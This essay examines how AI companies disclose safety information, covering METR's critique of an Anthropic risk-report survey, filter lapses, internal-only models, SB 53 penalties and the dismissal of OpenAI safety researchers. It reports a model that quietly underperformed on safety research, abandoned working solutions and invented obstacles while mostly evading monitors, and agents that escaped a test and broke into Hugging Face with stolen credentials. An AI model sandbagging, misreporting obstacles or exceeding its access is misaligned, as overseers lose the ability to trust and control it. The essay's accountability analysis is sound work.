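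Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and more detail at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was keeping them. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July without a model card and didn't publish one until August.

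Journalists and campaigners noticed these gaps quickly, but the companies faced few consequences beyond some bad publicity. A large developer that did the same today would probably break California's SB 53.

### METR's check on Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether a published report supports its conclusion. METR tried this with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

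METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while privately putting the chance at 40%.
- The survey opened by announcing that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent messages to these five, but not to the others, asking them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
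- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never answered the question directly.

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that progress might speed up enormously without full automation if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR concluded in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating if it had seen only the report. It accepted the rating because it had tested the model itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

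This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can find faults in a risk report and get some of them fixed, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. It also shows the risk of relying on such a report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was apparently right, but its published evidence did not establish that, and few readers could have spotted the survey's problems because Anthropic hadn't published the questions.

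METR had far more access in the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. The public therefore got a better-informed assessment than in May but saw less of the evidence behind it.

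Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It isn't clear whether METR's review had anything to do with this.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

Companies have also volunteered information that outsiders could hardly have found. The clearest case is Anthropic's disclosure that it left bioweapon filters off for eleven months. About 50,000 contractors who rated and tested its models had produced some 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logging, so dangerous conversations could be found only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that, before April 2026, somebody planning an attack could probably have been hired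 by one of its vendors.

Anthropic then had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people who were testing the filters on purpose. Employees read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised the risk rating in its February report from very low to low, because that report had overlooked the contractors' platforms.

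OpenAI published a similarly awkward finding in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Employees had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI compared its performance on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company never found the exact cause.

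These disclosures are strong evidence against the view that companies publish only what flatters them. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to reveal. But nobody outside the companies knows what they chose not to disclose. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and code and asked it to review part of the August report. In the review, which Anthropic published, the model objected that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, when it could have published a less specific account.

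Readers can also misunderstand what a company does disclose. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described the higher rating as applying to "smaller hazards", nearly the opposite of catastrophic harm.

### Models that only the company uses

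The same August report revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company uses it heavily for its own research and engineering and has no plans to release it. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

The public would have learned nothing about Model 2 from a framework based on releases, because the model wasn't released. But a model can be dangerous without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test inside the company and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

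Anthropic's policy closes part of this gap. If the company decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision. If it decides that the extra risk isn't significant, it needn't mention the model, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to challenge.

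METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four leading companies, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating without permission. It gave outsiders a view of all four at once, but it covered four weeks and came out in May, by which time the companies could already have been using newer models. The confidential summaries that California receives may cover some of those newer models, but the public depends mostly on what each company volunteers.

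### What a breach costs

California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53. The closest thing to a test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its framework.

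The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face the law's strictest rules. There is also little public evidence that customers have left a company because of a broken promise or a bad risk report. Investors may matter more, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them, and such claims can far exceed $1 million.

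Publication has probably had its largest effect on policy. Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Legislators could require every large developer to publish a framework partly because a dozen companies had already shown it was possible. This effect is valuable, but it is different from holding a company accountable for a specific breach.

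### Why a company may write less

If penalties become heavier, companies may disclose less. A company that thinks only about its own costs will publish bad news if:

> cost of admitting it < chance of being found out × cost of being found out

As a made-up example, suppose that admitting a lapse would do the company 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding it would do 40. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the lapse, hiding it does 4 units of harm on average, so the company keeps quiet. An external reviewer with good access might raise the chance to 50%. Hiding the lapse would then do 20 units of harm on average, and the company would be better off admitting it.

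Now suppose a regulator adds a fine of 30 for the lapse itself, whether or not the company admits it. Admitting the lapse then costs 40, while hiding it costs half of 70, or 35, so the company goes back to hiding it. A regulator that wants to hear about lapses should therefore punish concealment and false statements more heavily than the lapses themselves. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for pilots who report their own honest mistakes.

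Real companies have other motives too. Anthropic said it disclosed the problem with its filters partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. But the incentive also affects what companies promise. SB 53 lets California penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet its legal duties. SaferAI found the voluntary policy more comprehensive, but a company that broke only its voluntary policy might not break the law.

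Companies also decide what to measure. They can avoid an embarrassing result by never running the test, or by asking a question whose lowest answer option is "below 50%". Outsiders who compare a company's conduct with its published evidence can't correct for evidence the company never collected.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dispute.

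OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had done.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications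 about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak trade secrets, and METR's reviews would end quickly if companies couldn't trust their staff to follow the rules. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to a reviewer, because they don't know what the three researchers did wrong either. OpenAI's report on its underperforming model, published less than four weeks later, suggests that at least some unwelcome findings were still reaching the public.

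The law probably offers such employees little help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to company managers, but an independent evaluator such as METR is neither an authority nor a manager. A company and a reviewer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before a review, on what employees may discuss and whom to ask when unsure. They could publish that agreement without revealing secrets, and outsiders could then compare the company's accusation with its own rules in a case like this one.
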